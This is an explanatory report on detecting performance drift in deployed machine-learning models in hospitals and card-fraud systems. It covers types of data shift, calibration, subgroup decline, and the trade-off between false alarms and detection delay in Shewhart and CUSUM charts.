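# Detecting when deployed AI systems deviate from expected behaviour in finance and healthcare

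## The watched model and its monitor

Monitoring a deployed AI system means collecting data on it while it works and checking whether it still behaves as expected. Most of these systems are machine learning models: programs that derive a rule from past examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Hospitals use them to read scans and to predict which patients will deteriorate. Banks and card companies use them to score loan applications and payments. Errors in these settings can be harmful, and they can go unnoticed because a model that has become less accurate still returns outputs of the right form at the usual speed. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, calls such problems silent failures, meaning that they produce no software error but still harm the people who depend on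 the system.

Testing before release catches some of these problems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that such tests mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the conditions of real use. Those conditions also change after testing, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or thieves change their methods. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) cites a model that predicted which patients would need admission to hospital, based on their state when they reached the emergency department. It relied on breathing rate and on how the patient had arrived. COVID-19 altered both, and the model's performance fell, which no test before the pandemic could have shown.

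*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review that present a monitoring method or tool, only nine evaluated it in live production.

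### Two systems

The watched model is the deployed AI system, and the monitor is a separate procedure that checks it and can raise an alarm. They are easy to confuse because, in both finance and medicine, each looks for something unusual. A fraud model looks for unusual payments, while its monitor looks for unusual behaviour by the model, such as a sudden halving in the number of payments it flags. The difference matters when thieves obtain a batch of card numbers, because a sound fraud model then flags more payments than usual. A monitor that only counts flags will raise an alarm even though the model is working correctly.

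A monitor can be as simple as a weekly count with a limit on it, or it can consist of AI models. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five networks at Stanford to find bleeding on head scans. They ran the networks beside a commercial bleed detector and counted how many of the five agreed with it on each scan. Hospitals have no access to the inside of such a product, but this monitor needs only the same scans and the product's yes-or-no output.

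### One scan and one payment

Bleeding inside the skull is an emergency, and doctors look for it with computed tomography (CT), an X-ray technique that images the head in slices. A bleed detector flags suspicious scans so that a radiologist opens them sooner. Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, ran a commercial detector from the company Aidoc on 2,153 emergency scans over three months at Geneva University Hospitals. The final radiology reports recorded a bleed in 331 of them. The detector flagged 278 of these, a sensitivity (the share of true cases flagged) of 84%. It also flagged 101 of the 1,822 scans without a bleed, for a specificity (the share of scans without a bleed that were correctly left unflagged) of about 94%.

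One of the 53 bleeds the detector missed was a subacute subdural haematoma, a collection of blood some days old under the brain's outer membrane. The scan was the input and "no bleed" was the output. A radiology resident, a doctor in specialist training, recorded the bleed in a preliminary report, and a senior radiologist then checked and signed the final one. Neither doctor could see the detector's result, because the researchers hid it for the study. In ordinary use, a flag would have drawn attention to the scan, and without one the scan would have waited its turn. The miss became known only when the final report supplied the outcome label, which is the later-established truth about a case. Once all the reports were in, the Geneva labels consisted of 331 bleeds and 1,822 scans without one.

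Card fraud is much rarer. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues examined more than 75 million online payments, about 0.2% of which were fraudulent. Even so, the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) put payment fraud of all kinds in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion for 2024. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, the Geneva detector's specificity would be useless, because in a million payments it would flag about 55,000 genuine ones to catch at most 2,000 frauds. Fraud models therefore give each payment a score, and staff check the highest-scoring ones first. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day.

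Because the score estimates the probability of fraud, it can also be judged on calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If 300 of every 1,000 payments with a score of 0.30 turn out to be fraudulent, the model is well calibrated at that level. If only 150 do, the score is twice the actual fraud rate.

A payment also passes through more stages than a scan. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes the usual arrangement. Within milliseconds, the terminal checks the PIN, the balance and the status of the card, and simple if-then rules block the most obvious frauds. The remaining payments go to hand-written scoring rules and the learned model, along with a summary of the cardholder's recent spending. The riskiest payments trigger alerts, and investigators phone the cardholders. Suppose someone uses a stolen card number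 to spend €60 online, and the model gives the payment a score of 0.04, which is too low for an alert, so nobody looks at it. Nine days later the cardholder reads her statement and disputes the charge, and the card company labels the payment as fraud. If she had overlooked the charge, the company would have recorded it as genuine, as it does by default when enough time passes without a dispute.

Label delay is the time between a model's output and its outcome label, and nine days is a realistic figure. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that the operator of a working fraud system had blocked 1% of fraudulent cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority after a week to ten days. In some clinical settings, labels lag by months or years, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026).

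A monitor can take a reading at each point along these chains.

| Point in the chain | Bleed detector | Card-fraud model | When the signal exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Scanner, slice thickness, patient's age | Amount, merchant, time of day | At once |
| Output | Share of scans with a flag | Spread of scores, share above the alert level | At once |
| Decision | How often radiologists disagree with the detector | Share of alerts that investigators confirm as fraud | After the human check |
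| Outcome | Final report | Dispute, or no dispute by the cut-off date | After the final report; days or weeks for payments |

Early signals are plentiful, but they measure accuracy only indirectly. Inputs can change without reducing accuracy, and accuracy can fall while the inputs look much the same. Investigators' findings arrive sooner than disputes but cover only the cards that somebody checked, so they help measure false positives but provide very little information about fraud that the model scored at 0.04. Outcome labels measure accuracy directly but arrive last. They can also be wrong, since the radiology labels depend on a radiologist's reading and most card transactions are labelled legitimate because the customer didn't dispute them.

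### How expected behaviour is fixed

Identifying a deviation requires a statement of what was expected, and the most explicit kind is a specification. Feng and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts blood pressure, whose maker states that forecast and measurement will agree to within 5 millimetres of mercury 95% of the time. Errors within that specification are expected. Quality engineers call the predictable scatter in any process common-cause variation. A monitor should respond only to special-cause variation, which reflects an unexpected change.

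Many products come with no such promise, and the obvious substitute, the model's record in validation studies, is a weak one. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, reported a pooled sensitivity of 89.9% for commercial bleed detectors, nearly six points above the Geneva result. Pedrini and colleagues compared their results with earlier studies of the same Aidoc product and found that sensitivity ranged from 68% to 92%, partly because patients and study methods differed. A hospital that expected 92% might get an alarm in its first month even though its detector had not changed, while one that expected 68% might get no alarm even if its detector lost a quarter of its sensitivity. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*,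 note that independent clinical validation of these products remains limited.

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends as much on the mix of patients as on the product. At Stanford, Fang and colleagues reported bleeds in close to 30% of head scans for emergency patients, 15% for in-patients and 5% for out-patients. A detector with the Geneva sensitivity and specificity would be right in about 87% of its flags for emergency patients and 44% for out-patients. If the emergency figure were used as the benchmark for out-patients, a model whose performance had not changed would appear to be failing.

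For these reasons, monitors usually rely on a reference period, a stretch of past operation at the same site that was judged acceptable and defines expected behaviour from then on. The idea comes from factories, which use control charts to plot a measurement over time with limits around its normal range. NIST's *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?* records that Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched a modern control chart in a memorandum on 16 May 1924 and published a book on the method in 1931. Users of such charts first use historical data to set preliminary limits (Phase I). *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* explains that they also use this phase to check whether the process was in control while the data were coming in. They apply the limits to new data only after this (Phase II). Banks do something similar in model validation, where staff who did not build a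 credit model test it and keep comparing its forecasts with actual defaults. US supervisors have written this practice into guidance. Feng and colleagues caution that the factory methods assume more uniform data, and more control over how the data arise, than a hospital has.

The check in Phase I is easy to skip, but a fault left in the reference data can hide later ones. Suppose a card company takes ten weeks as its reference. In a normal week its model flags 0.50% of payments, with a week-to-week standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.02 percentage points. The company sets limits three standard deviations either side of the average, at 0.44% and 0.56%. But suppose a broken data feed had pushed the share up to 0.70% in two of the ten weeks, and nobody noticed. The average becomes 0.54%, the standard deviation grows to about 0.08 points, and the limits move out to roughly 0.29% and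 0.79%. When the feed breaks again, the share returns to 0.70%, which is now within the limits, so no alarm follows.

Statisticians call this effect masking. *VSCOUT* (Martinez, 2026) proposes a two-pass solution. The first pass fits a neural network to the historical data, then uses several outlier detectors and a search for abrupt changes to identify suspect observations. The second removes these observations and refines the network on the remaining data. The method beat older ones on simulated and benchmark data, but conditions in a live hospital or bank are quite different. Automatic cleaning can also remove rare but legitimate data, such as holiday spending, and the monitor may then raise a false alarm every December.

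Cleaning the reference data doesn't help if the fault was present throughout. In Geneva the detector missed 27 of 65 purely subdural bleeds. If the hospital adopted those three months as its reference, a miss rate above 40% for this kind of bleed would become expected behaviour, and the monitor would not raise an alert while that rate persisted. Comparison with a reference period measures only change, so somebody has to judge whether the detector's initial performance is good enough before the monitor goes live.

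### Alarms and their errors

A monitor turns its comparison into a decision by means of a threshold, the value at which a number triggers action. In the general form that *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) sets out for input data, one computes a distance between recent cases and reference cases and reports a shift when the distance exceeds a chosen value. Dolin and colleagues write the version for performance as

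M₀ − M₁ > τ

where M₀ is the model's performance in the earlier period, M₁ its performance in the later one, and τ the largest drop that its users will tolerate. With M₀ at 84% and τ at 5 percentage points, the threshold is a sensitivity of 79%. An alarm is the monitor's signal that the figure has crossed the threshold, say at 76%.

Nobody observes M₁ directly, only an estimate of it from the cases seen so far. Geneva had about 25 bleeds a week. A detector whose true sensitivity stays at 84% will by chance catch 19 or fewer of 25 bleeds (76% or less) in about one week out of five. A naive weekly check against the 79% line would therefore raise around ten false alarms a year, when nothing that matters had changed. To address this, Dolin and colleagues want a formal statistical test with a known error rate instead of a bare comparison of two percentages.

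The opposite error is a missed deviation, a real departure that sets off no alarm. The card company's second feed failure, at 0.70%, was missed because the limit had drifted up to 0.79%.

Both errors are the monitor's and are distinct from those of the watched model, which has its own threshold. If a fraud model sends every payment that scores above 0.90 to an investigator, 0.90 is the model's threshold, and a genuine payment that scores 0.95 is the model's false positive. Fraud teams often call that a false alarm too. When a monitor judges single cases, whether it has made an error depends on whether the model's output was correct. Fang and colleagues, for example, count a false alarm whenever their five networks cast doubt on a correct output.

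Detection delay is the time, or the number of cases, between the start of a deviation and a correct alarm. Feng and colleagues simulated a blood-pressure model with one new patient at each step. They changed the relation between inputs and outcomes at step 30 and got an alarm at step 35, a delay of five patients. At the Geneva scanning rate, five patients would take about five hours. A card company that waits for disputes would have to add the label delay, so its five cases could be more than a week old before the monitor could count any of them.

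## The ways a deployed model can deviate

A deviation can start in the cases that reach the watched model, in the data that describe those cases, or in the model itself. Some notation helps to keep these apart. Let X stand for the inputs of a case, Y for its outcome label and f for the model, so that f(X) is the output. P(X) is the distribution of inputs and P(Y) the frequency of each outcome. P(Y|X) is the probability of an outcome among cases with given inputs, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs among cases with a given outcome. A rule of probability links the four:

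P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

Each side describes the whole stream of cases, so any change in the stream must alter at least one factor on each side.

| Deviation | What changes | Medical example | Financial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-feed fault | The recorded inputs stop describing the case correctly | A laboratory feed switches units | Payment amounts arrive in cents instead of euros |
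| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs; the risk for given inputs stays the same | A model trained on elderly patients serves a younger clinic | Advertising brings a lender more first-time borrowers, who repay as such borrowers always did |
| Label shift | The frequency of outcomes; cases of each outcome look as before | Flu season | Thieves obtain more card numbers and use them in familiar ways |
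| Concept drift | The risk for given inputs | A new guideline lowers the blood-sugar level that counts as diabetes | After a rise in interest rates, applicants with the same details default more often |
| Loss of calibration | The match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies | Patients with a predicted 10% risk of kidney injury suffer it 5% of the time | Loans with a predicted default rate of 2% default at 4% |
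| Subgroup decline | Accuracy within one group | Pneumonia predictions worsen mainly for Black patients | Default predictions worsen only for the self-employed |
| Unannounced version change | The model f | A vendor updates a mammogram reader overnight | A supplier retrains a fraud score, and the old alert level now flags twice as many payments |
| Single wrong output | Nothing in the stream | A detector with its usual sensitivity misses one bleed | One stolen-card payment of €60 scores 0.04 |

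The rows overlap because a feed fault, a shift in the cases or a new version can each cause loss of calibration or subgroup decline.

### Changes in the cases

Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, define each shift by what moves and what stays fixed. With 0 for the reference period and 1 for the present, their definitions are:

- Covariate shift: P₁(X) ≠ P₀(X), while P₁(Y|X) = P₀(Y|X)
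- Label shift: P₁(Y) ≠ P₀(Y), while P₁(X|Y) = P₀(X|Y)
- Concept drift: P₁(Y|X) ≠ P₀(Y|X), in its pure form while P₁(X) = P₀(X)

Suppose a model that flags emergency patients who probably have flu catches 80% of those who have it and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. In October, 5% of patients have flu and the model flags 13.5% of all patients. In January, 25% have flu and it flags 27.5%. The flagged share doubles because more patients have flu. Flu patients look the same as they did in October and the model still catches 80% of them, so this is label shift. A monitor that only counts flags would raise a false alarm, as it would after a theft of card numbers.

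The scores behind the flags, however, can lose calibration under label shift, because the odds of disease rise by the same factor for every patient, here about 6.3. Symptoms that implied a 30% probability of flu in October imply a 73% probability in January. A model that still gives a patient with those symptoms a score of 0.30 understates the risk, even though it ranks patients as well as before.

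Flu season also changes the inputs, because more patients arrive with a fever, so comparing inputs alone cannot distinguish it from covariate shift. Distinguishing them requires checking whether patients with the same symptoms still have the same probability of flu, which they do not in January. When a hospital opens a ward for the elderly, pneumonia also becomes more common, but an 80-year-old with a given set of readings has the same risk as before, so this is covariate shift. It can still lower accuracy if the model always performed poorly on 80-year-olds and the hospital now treats more of them.

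Card fraud also shows how label shift differs from concept drift. In label shift, thieves get hold of more card numbers but spend as they did before, so fraud becomes more common but looks the same. In concept drift, they might switch to small grocery payments, which used to be safe, so the risk rises for those payments and not for others. The model then ranks payments wrongly, and no single correction applied to all its scores will fix the ranking.

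Pure concept drift does not show up in a model's inputs or outputs, so detecting it requires outcome labels or a proxy for them. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, demonstrated this on 1.37 million loans from the online lender Lending Club. He altered the recorded outcomes but not the application data, and four measures based on inputs and scores did not change at all. The set-up guaranteed this result, because none of the measures used the outcomes.

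Real events seldom fit only one definition. In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) report the view of an expert group that the UK medicines regulator convened. Their example is COVID-19 vaccination, which made the disease rarer and changed how often it led to death. They suggest that staff first check whether performance has fallen, then look for changes in patients and measurements, and then review how labels are assigned. Checking in this order helps to find likely causes, but it cannot show how much each one contributed to a fall in performance.

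### Changes in the data and the model

A laboratory feed that changes units without notice is harder to classify. Doctors use a blood test called D-dimer to help rule out clots. Laboratories report it in either of two units, one of which gives numbers about twice as large for the same blood. Suppose a model uses the larger numbers and treats a result under 500 as reassuring. If the feed switches to the other unit, a result that would have read 800 arrives as 400, and the model treats it as reassuring. Both numbers are plausible, so a check for impossible values would not flag either.

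By the formal definitions, the distribution of recorded inputs has shifted, and concept drift has occurred because a recorded 400 now corresponds to a different risk, even though the patients themselves have not changed. The sign of a fault is that one field halves on one date while every other field stays the same. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) note in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* that correcting a technical error can restore a model's performance, whereas a real shift often requires recalibration or retraining. A model retrained on the halved numbers would fail as soon as somebody repaired the feed. Financial data have such faults as well. In 2022, a coding error led the credit bureau Equifax to send lenders wrong scores.

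A new scanner produces different images of the same patients. If it only makes every image slightly brighter, and the model's output does not depend on brightness, a monitor that compares pixel values will alarm on the first day although no output has changed. Other changes do affect the output. Rotalinti and colleagues cite an evaluation in which a software update to mammography equipment tripled the share of women whom an unchanged AI model would have recalled for further tests. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* reports that some breast ultrasound models performed well after an update and others generalised poorly.

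A model can rank cases as well as it did before deployment and still flag too many of them. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google model on mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. It recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one from the same maker. The team then ran the model at 12 London sites in 2023, without letting it affect care, using a threshold based on images from 2016. It recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen healthy case, was 0.98, the same as on the older images. AUC depends only on ranking, so it does not show whether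 the threshold has become too low. The team raised the threshold, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

A version change replaces f with a different function while the cases stay the same. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the commercial mammogram reader Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the 737 cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. This was a net gain, as 58 cancers rose to the top score and 11 dropped out of it. Among 200 cancers that appeared between screenings, 23 rose and 24 dropped. A clinic that sends only top-scoring images to a second radiologist would catch more cancers after the update but miss some that the old version had caught.

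The best check for a silent update is to replay a stored set of cases, since the same model should give the same outputs for the same inputs. This is harder with models that write free text, because their answers can vary from one run to the next. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 answered radiology examination questions twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Either an update or chance variation may explain much of that difference.

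Rotalinti and colleagues classify a deliberate change of decision threshold as concept drift because it alters what a positive result means. Such a change fits better with version changes, because the relation between patients and disease stays the same and an engineer can quickly reverse it.

### What an average can hide

In symbols, a calibrated model satisfies, for every score p:

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

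A model can lose calibration without ranking cases any worse. If all its risk estimates double, the order of the cases and the AUC stay the same. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which ranking held steady over nine years while calibration decayed. How much this matters depends on the use. A bank that lends to the best 80% of applicants will still choose the same people, but if it also sets interest rates by predicted default, it will charge them the wrong rates.

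Overall accuracy can also stay the same while the model becomes less accurate for one group of patients. Suppose 90% of patients belong to a large group and 10% to a small one. If accuracy rises from 92% to 93% in the large group and falls from 90% to 81% in the small one, overall accuracy stays at 91.8%.

Before: 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 90% = 91.8%

After: 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 81% = 91.8%

Among 10,000 patients, the model makes 820 errors in each period. Errors in the large group fall from 720 to 630, while errors in the small group rise from 100 to 190. Patients in the small group now face almost twice the risk of a wrong result, but a monitor of overall accuracy would not detect the change.

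A model's performance can decline more for one group of patients than for another. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, built models to predict complications after surgery and followed them through 1.7 million operations on US veterans from 2013 to 2023. The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and White patients, but more so for Black patients. When the researchers updated it in response to overall performance, accuracy improved in both groups but the gap between them remained. In the same model, the calibration gap between men and women narrowed because calibration got worse for men. Since a gap can shrink in this way, monitoring needs to track each group's performance as well as the difference between groups.

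A model's average performance can also worsen when its performance within each group has hardly changed. Davis, Walsh and Matheny followed a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that estimates a patient's risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt. During its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the figure jumped to 136 because the hospital had begun to apply the model to a much broader population. Among patients like those in the original population, it was still 22. Retraining would have been an odd response, since the jump came from a decision about where to use the model.

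A deviation can also be as small as a single wrong output from a model that is otherwise working normally. The Geneva detector missed 16% of bleeds in ordinary operation, so one more miss is not evidence of drift, however serious it is for the patient. Some single errors do have a special cause, such as a data anomaly, which Guan and colleagues define as an input outside the range of the training data. An unreadable image or an extreme laboratory value, for example, can produce a confident but badly wrong answer while every average stays normal.

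### Detectable, important and harmful change

A change is statistically detectable if chance would rarely produce a difference of that size. With enough data, almost any change is detectable. Suppose a card company handles a million payments a week, whose amounts have a standard deviation of €100, and the average payment rises from €50.00 to €50.50. Chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 2,000 comparisons, but nobody at the company would do anything differently because of it.

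A change is practically important if somebody should act on it, but this does not prove that the model has become worse. Flu season is important because the hospital needs more beds. A surge of alerts, such as the one from a widely used sepsis model in 2020, is important because nurses have to answer the alerts whatever their cause.

Harm, in the technical sense, refers to the model's errors and their cost. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that raises the model's expected loss too far above its normal level. With R for expected loss and ε for the tolerated increase, this reads:

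R₁ > R₀ + ε

The loss has to reflect how harmful each type of error is. If the Geneva detector began to miss 66 bleeds instead of 53, while its false flags fell from 101 to 51, it would make 37 fewer errors and its accuracy would rise. But if one missed bleed is as bad as 20 false flags, its total loss would rise by 18%.

Many researchers argue that most drift alarms concern harmless change. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every drift test was highly significant but none was operationally meaningful. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested detectors more systematically in *When to Trust a PFN*. They applied 15 existing detectors and one of their own to 14 datasets, using models that make predictions from tables of data. On census data about income, the models' accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points after the data shifted, yet 12 of the 15 existing detectors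 alarmed on every batch. On credit-default data, accuracy fell by 2.8 points, and nine detectors alarmed at least 99% of the time. The new detector raised no alarms on the census data. But on records of bank marketing and diabetes readmissions, it alarmed on more than 90% of batches, and more than half of the existing detectors raised fewer false alarms than it.

No monitor that uses only inputs can track harm exactly. Let E be the set of inputs on which the model errs, and let P₀ and P₁ be the input distributions before and after a shift. If only the inputs shift, accuracy falls by P₁(E) − P₀(E), which depends only on the net share of cases that moves into E. A monitor that measures any shift in the inputs will also respond when cases move between regions the model handles well, even though accuracy stays the same.

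Nguyen and colleagues called a shift benign if accuracy fell by no more than 4.8 points, a limit derived from sample size and not from the consequences of errors. Accuracy on the bank-marketing data fell by 4.4 points, which counted as benign, but a hospital might well object to a loss of that size. Researchers also chose these datasets, so the results show how easily harmless change sets off alarms, but not what share of alarms in a working bank it causes. Alarms can also occur when nothing has changed. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) drew daily batches of 50 records from an unchanging dataset, and the population stability index, a measure of drift that banks favour, raised an alarm on all 30 days.

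Harmless drift can be an early warning. Suppose a hospital group installs a new scanner at one site, which produces 5% of its scans, and the model's accuracy on those scans is 80% instead of 92%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 points, too little for most accuracy monitors to catch. If the group then installs the scanner everywhere, the loss will be 12 points. A monitor of image properties could have raised an alarm at the first site. Early signals are also available before outcomes are known. In London, the high recall rate led Kelly and colleagues to review the threshold after about two weeks, whereas cancers missed by screening can take years to appear. Rotalinti and colleagues add that covariate shift may change how many patients exceed the threshold for treatment even when it leaves the model's ranking of patients intact.

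Both arguments are sound, and they concern different decisions. An input shift is a good reason to look at the data, check the feed and perhaps collect some labels early, but a poor reason to switch off or retrain a model. Rotalinti and colleagues therefore use one threshold for warnings and a higher one for intervention.

### A risk score for five million veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model called the Care Assessment Needs score to find patients who may need extra care. It ranks more than five million veterans by their probability of entering hospital or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied the version introduced in January 2019, which its developers had trained on data from 2016. They used the original formula to recalculate every veteran's score for each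 December from 2016 to 2020, then checked whether the veteran had entered hospital or died by the following March. This gave them 27.8 million observations on 7.2 million people. They classed veterans at or above the 90th percentile as high risk, a cut-off that several of the agency's offices use.

| December scores | Veterans admitted or dead within 90 days | High-risk flags that were correct | Sensitivity | Overall accuracy |
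|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 18.3% | 48% | 89.9% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 18.7% | 48% | 89.9% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 47% | 89.8% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 15.7% | 50% | 90.0% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 14.3% | 48% | 89.9% |

The share of correct flags fell by four percentage points, which Kolla and colleagues equate to 18,288 more false positives. Overall accuracy ended where it started because true positives fell by as much as true negatives rose. AUC was also stable, so a monitor that tracked either figure would have raised no alert. But calibration worsened, most of all among the veterans with the highest predicted risks.

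Kolla and colleagues identify two likely causes. The outcome became less common, and 19 inputs shifted markedly, including clinic visits, telehealth use, hospital stays and laboratory results. When they retrained the model without the inputs they suspected, the drift was no smaller. The lower outcome rate is the more likely cause. The score is a percentile, so it always marks about a tenth of veterans as high risk. If it still catches 48% of the veterans who go on to need hospital care or die, while the rate of those outcomes falls from 3.8% to 3.0%, the share of correct flags falls to about 14.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the observed drop.

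The reason for the fall in the outcome rate is less certain. Kolla and colleagues link the drift mainly to the COVID-19 pandemic, and most of the input shifts date from 2020. But the outcome rate fell most between the scores of December 2018 and those of December 2019. Follow-up for the December 2019 scores ended in March 2020, when the pandemic was only beginning to affect American hospitals. The study's two shorter comparison periods, 2016 to 2018 and 2019 to 2020, exclude this drop. Changes in case mix, diagnostic criteria or record quality could also lower an outcome rate, and the study does not separate their effects.

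The drift also affected a statistic the agency uses to judge its own care, the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit. That share fell only slightly, from 2.9% for the 2018 scores to 2.8% for the 2020 scores, but the proportion of those visits that went to veterans wrongly marked as high risk rose from 61% to 69%.

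## False alarms against detection delay

Suppose a hospital confirms 20 bleeds a week, and its detector's sensitivity, the share of bleeds it flags, falls from 90% to 80%. No single case reveals the change, because the detector missed some bleeds before it too. Seven misses in one week are much more likely after the fall, but they can happen without it. A monitor that never gave a false alarm would therefore have to ignore every such week, and it would never detect anything. To have no delay, a monitor would have to alarm at the first bleed after the fall. The detector still flags that bleed four times out of five, and the result then looks the same as any earlier hit, so the monitor could be sure of alarming on time only if it alarmed at every bleed.

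*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a retrospective on the mathematician Gary Lorden, describes the same conflict, in which procedures built for speed become "trigger-happy" and those built to avoid false alarms react late. Statisticians measure both false alarms and delay by the average run length, the expected number of cases before an alarm. When nothing has changed, this is the mean gap between false alarms and should be long. When a change is present from the start, it is the mean detection delay and should be short.

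### One week at a time

A Shewhart chart compares each new batch of cases with fixed limits and takes no account of earlier batches. For a proportion, the upper limit usually lies three standard deviations above the reference value:

limit = p₀ + 3 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p₀ is the reference miss rate, 0.10, and n is the number of bleeds in the week, 20. The standard deviation is 0.067 and the limit is just over 0.30, so the chart alarms at seven or more misses. If every bleed has the same independent chance of being missed, binomial probabilities give the run lengths for this limit and neighbouring ones.

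| Alarm at | Mean gap between false alarms | Mean delay after a fall to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 misses | 23 weeks | 2.7 weeks |
| 6 misses | 89 weeks | 5.1 weeks |
| 7 misses | 8 years | 11.5 weeks |
| 8 misses | 46 years | 31 weeks |

No row combines few false alarms with a short delay. The delays are long because the chart judges each week's count alone and ignores earlier weeks. Three successive weeks with five, six and five misses would not set off an alarm at the seven-miss limit, although a sound detector would almost never produce such a run. In *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, Halme and Koivunen (2026) say this reliance on the latest data point makes the chart slow to detect small changes.

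The seven-miss limit detects large changes faster. If the sensitivity fell to 50%, the limit would catch the drop in the first full week 94% of the time. Feng and colleagues also recommend Shewhart charts for isolated errors, which affect only one observation and so provide no evidence that could accumulate over time.

How tolerable a run length is depends on how often the chart receives a new point. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* shows that three-standard-deviation limits on both sides give one false alarm in about 370 points when the measurements follow a bell curve. That is about one every seven years for a chart with one point a week, but a card company that plotted a point every minute would get one about every six hours.

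### Evidence that accumulates

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which carries evidence forward from case to case. Its designer first chooses the change to look for, here a rise in the miss rate from θ₀ = 0.10 to θ₁ = 0.20. Each case then receives a weight, the logarithm of how much likelier its result is after the change than before:

- a miss: log(θ₁/θ₀) = log(0.20/0.10) = +0.693
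- a hit: log((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)) = log(0.80/0.90) = −0.118

*Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the same weights for monitoring surgeons, whose operations also have yes-or-no outcomes. Risk-adjusted versions vary the weights with the difficulty of each case, and researchers have tried one on chest X-ray AI.

The chart adds up the weights but never lets the sum drop below zero:

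Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Zₙ), with W₀ = 0

Zₙ is the weight of case n, and the monitor alarms when the running sum Wₙ reaches a threshold b. For the sequence hit, miss, hit, hit, miss, the sum stays at 0, rises to 0.693, falls to 0.575 and 0.458, and then rises to 1.151. It takes six hits to cancel one miss. Without the floor at zero, a long run of hits would push the sum far below zero, and the misses in a later decline would first have to bring it back up, delaying the alarm.

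Before the change, the sum loses 0.037 a case on average, so it hovers near zero. After the change it gains

0.20 × 0.693 − 0.80 × 0.118 = 0.044

a case and drifts upward until it crosses the threshold. If the hospital sets b so that false alarms are as rare as with the seven-miss Shewhart limit, a standard approximation puts CUSUM's mean delay at about 107 bleeds, or 5.4 weeks. The Shewhart chart takes 11.5 weeks to detect the same fall.

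Simulations based on doctors' behaviour show a larger gap. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* compared charts for spotting a practice that orders too many unnecessary bone scans. The Shewhart chart for proportions took 23.0 quarters on average to detect the change, while two forms of CUSUM took 6.7 and 7.2. An exponentially weighted moving average, which averages all past batches but gives recent ones more weight, took 5.5. CUSUM is therefore not always the fastest chart in practice, but both methods that use past data detected the change much sooner than the Shewhart chart, which doesn't use it.

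The size of a change relative to the noise is a better guide to choosing between Shewhart and CUSUM charts than whether the change is sudden or gradual. Textbooks often recommend Shewhart charts for sudden changes and CUSUM for gradual ones. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, for example, describes CUSUM as mainly a tool for gradual shifts. SAS's *XCHART Statement* recommends CUSUM for shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. The fall from 90% to 80% is sudden, but it is only 1.5 standard deviations of the weekly miss rate, so CUSUM suits it. A fall to 50% is six standard deviations, so either chart works.

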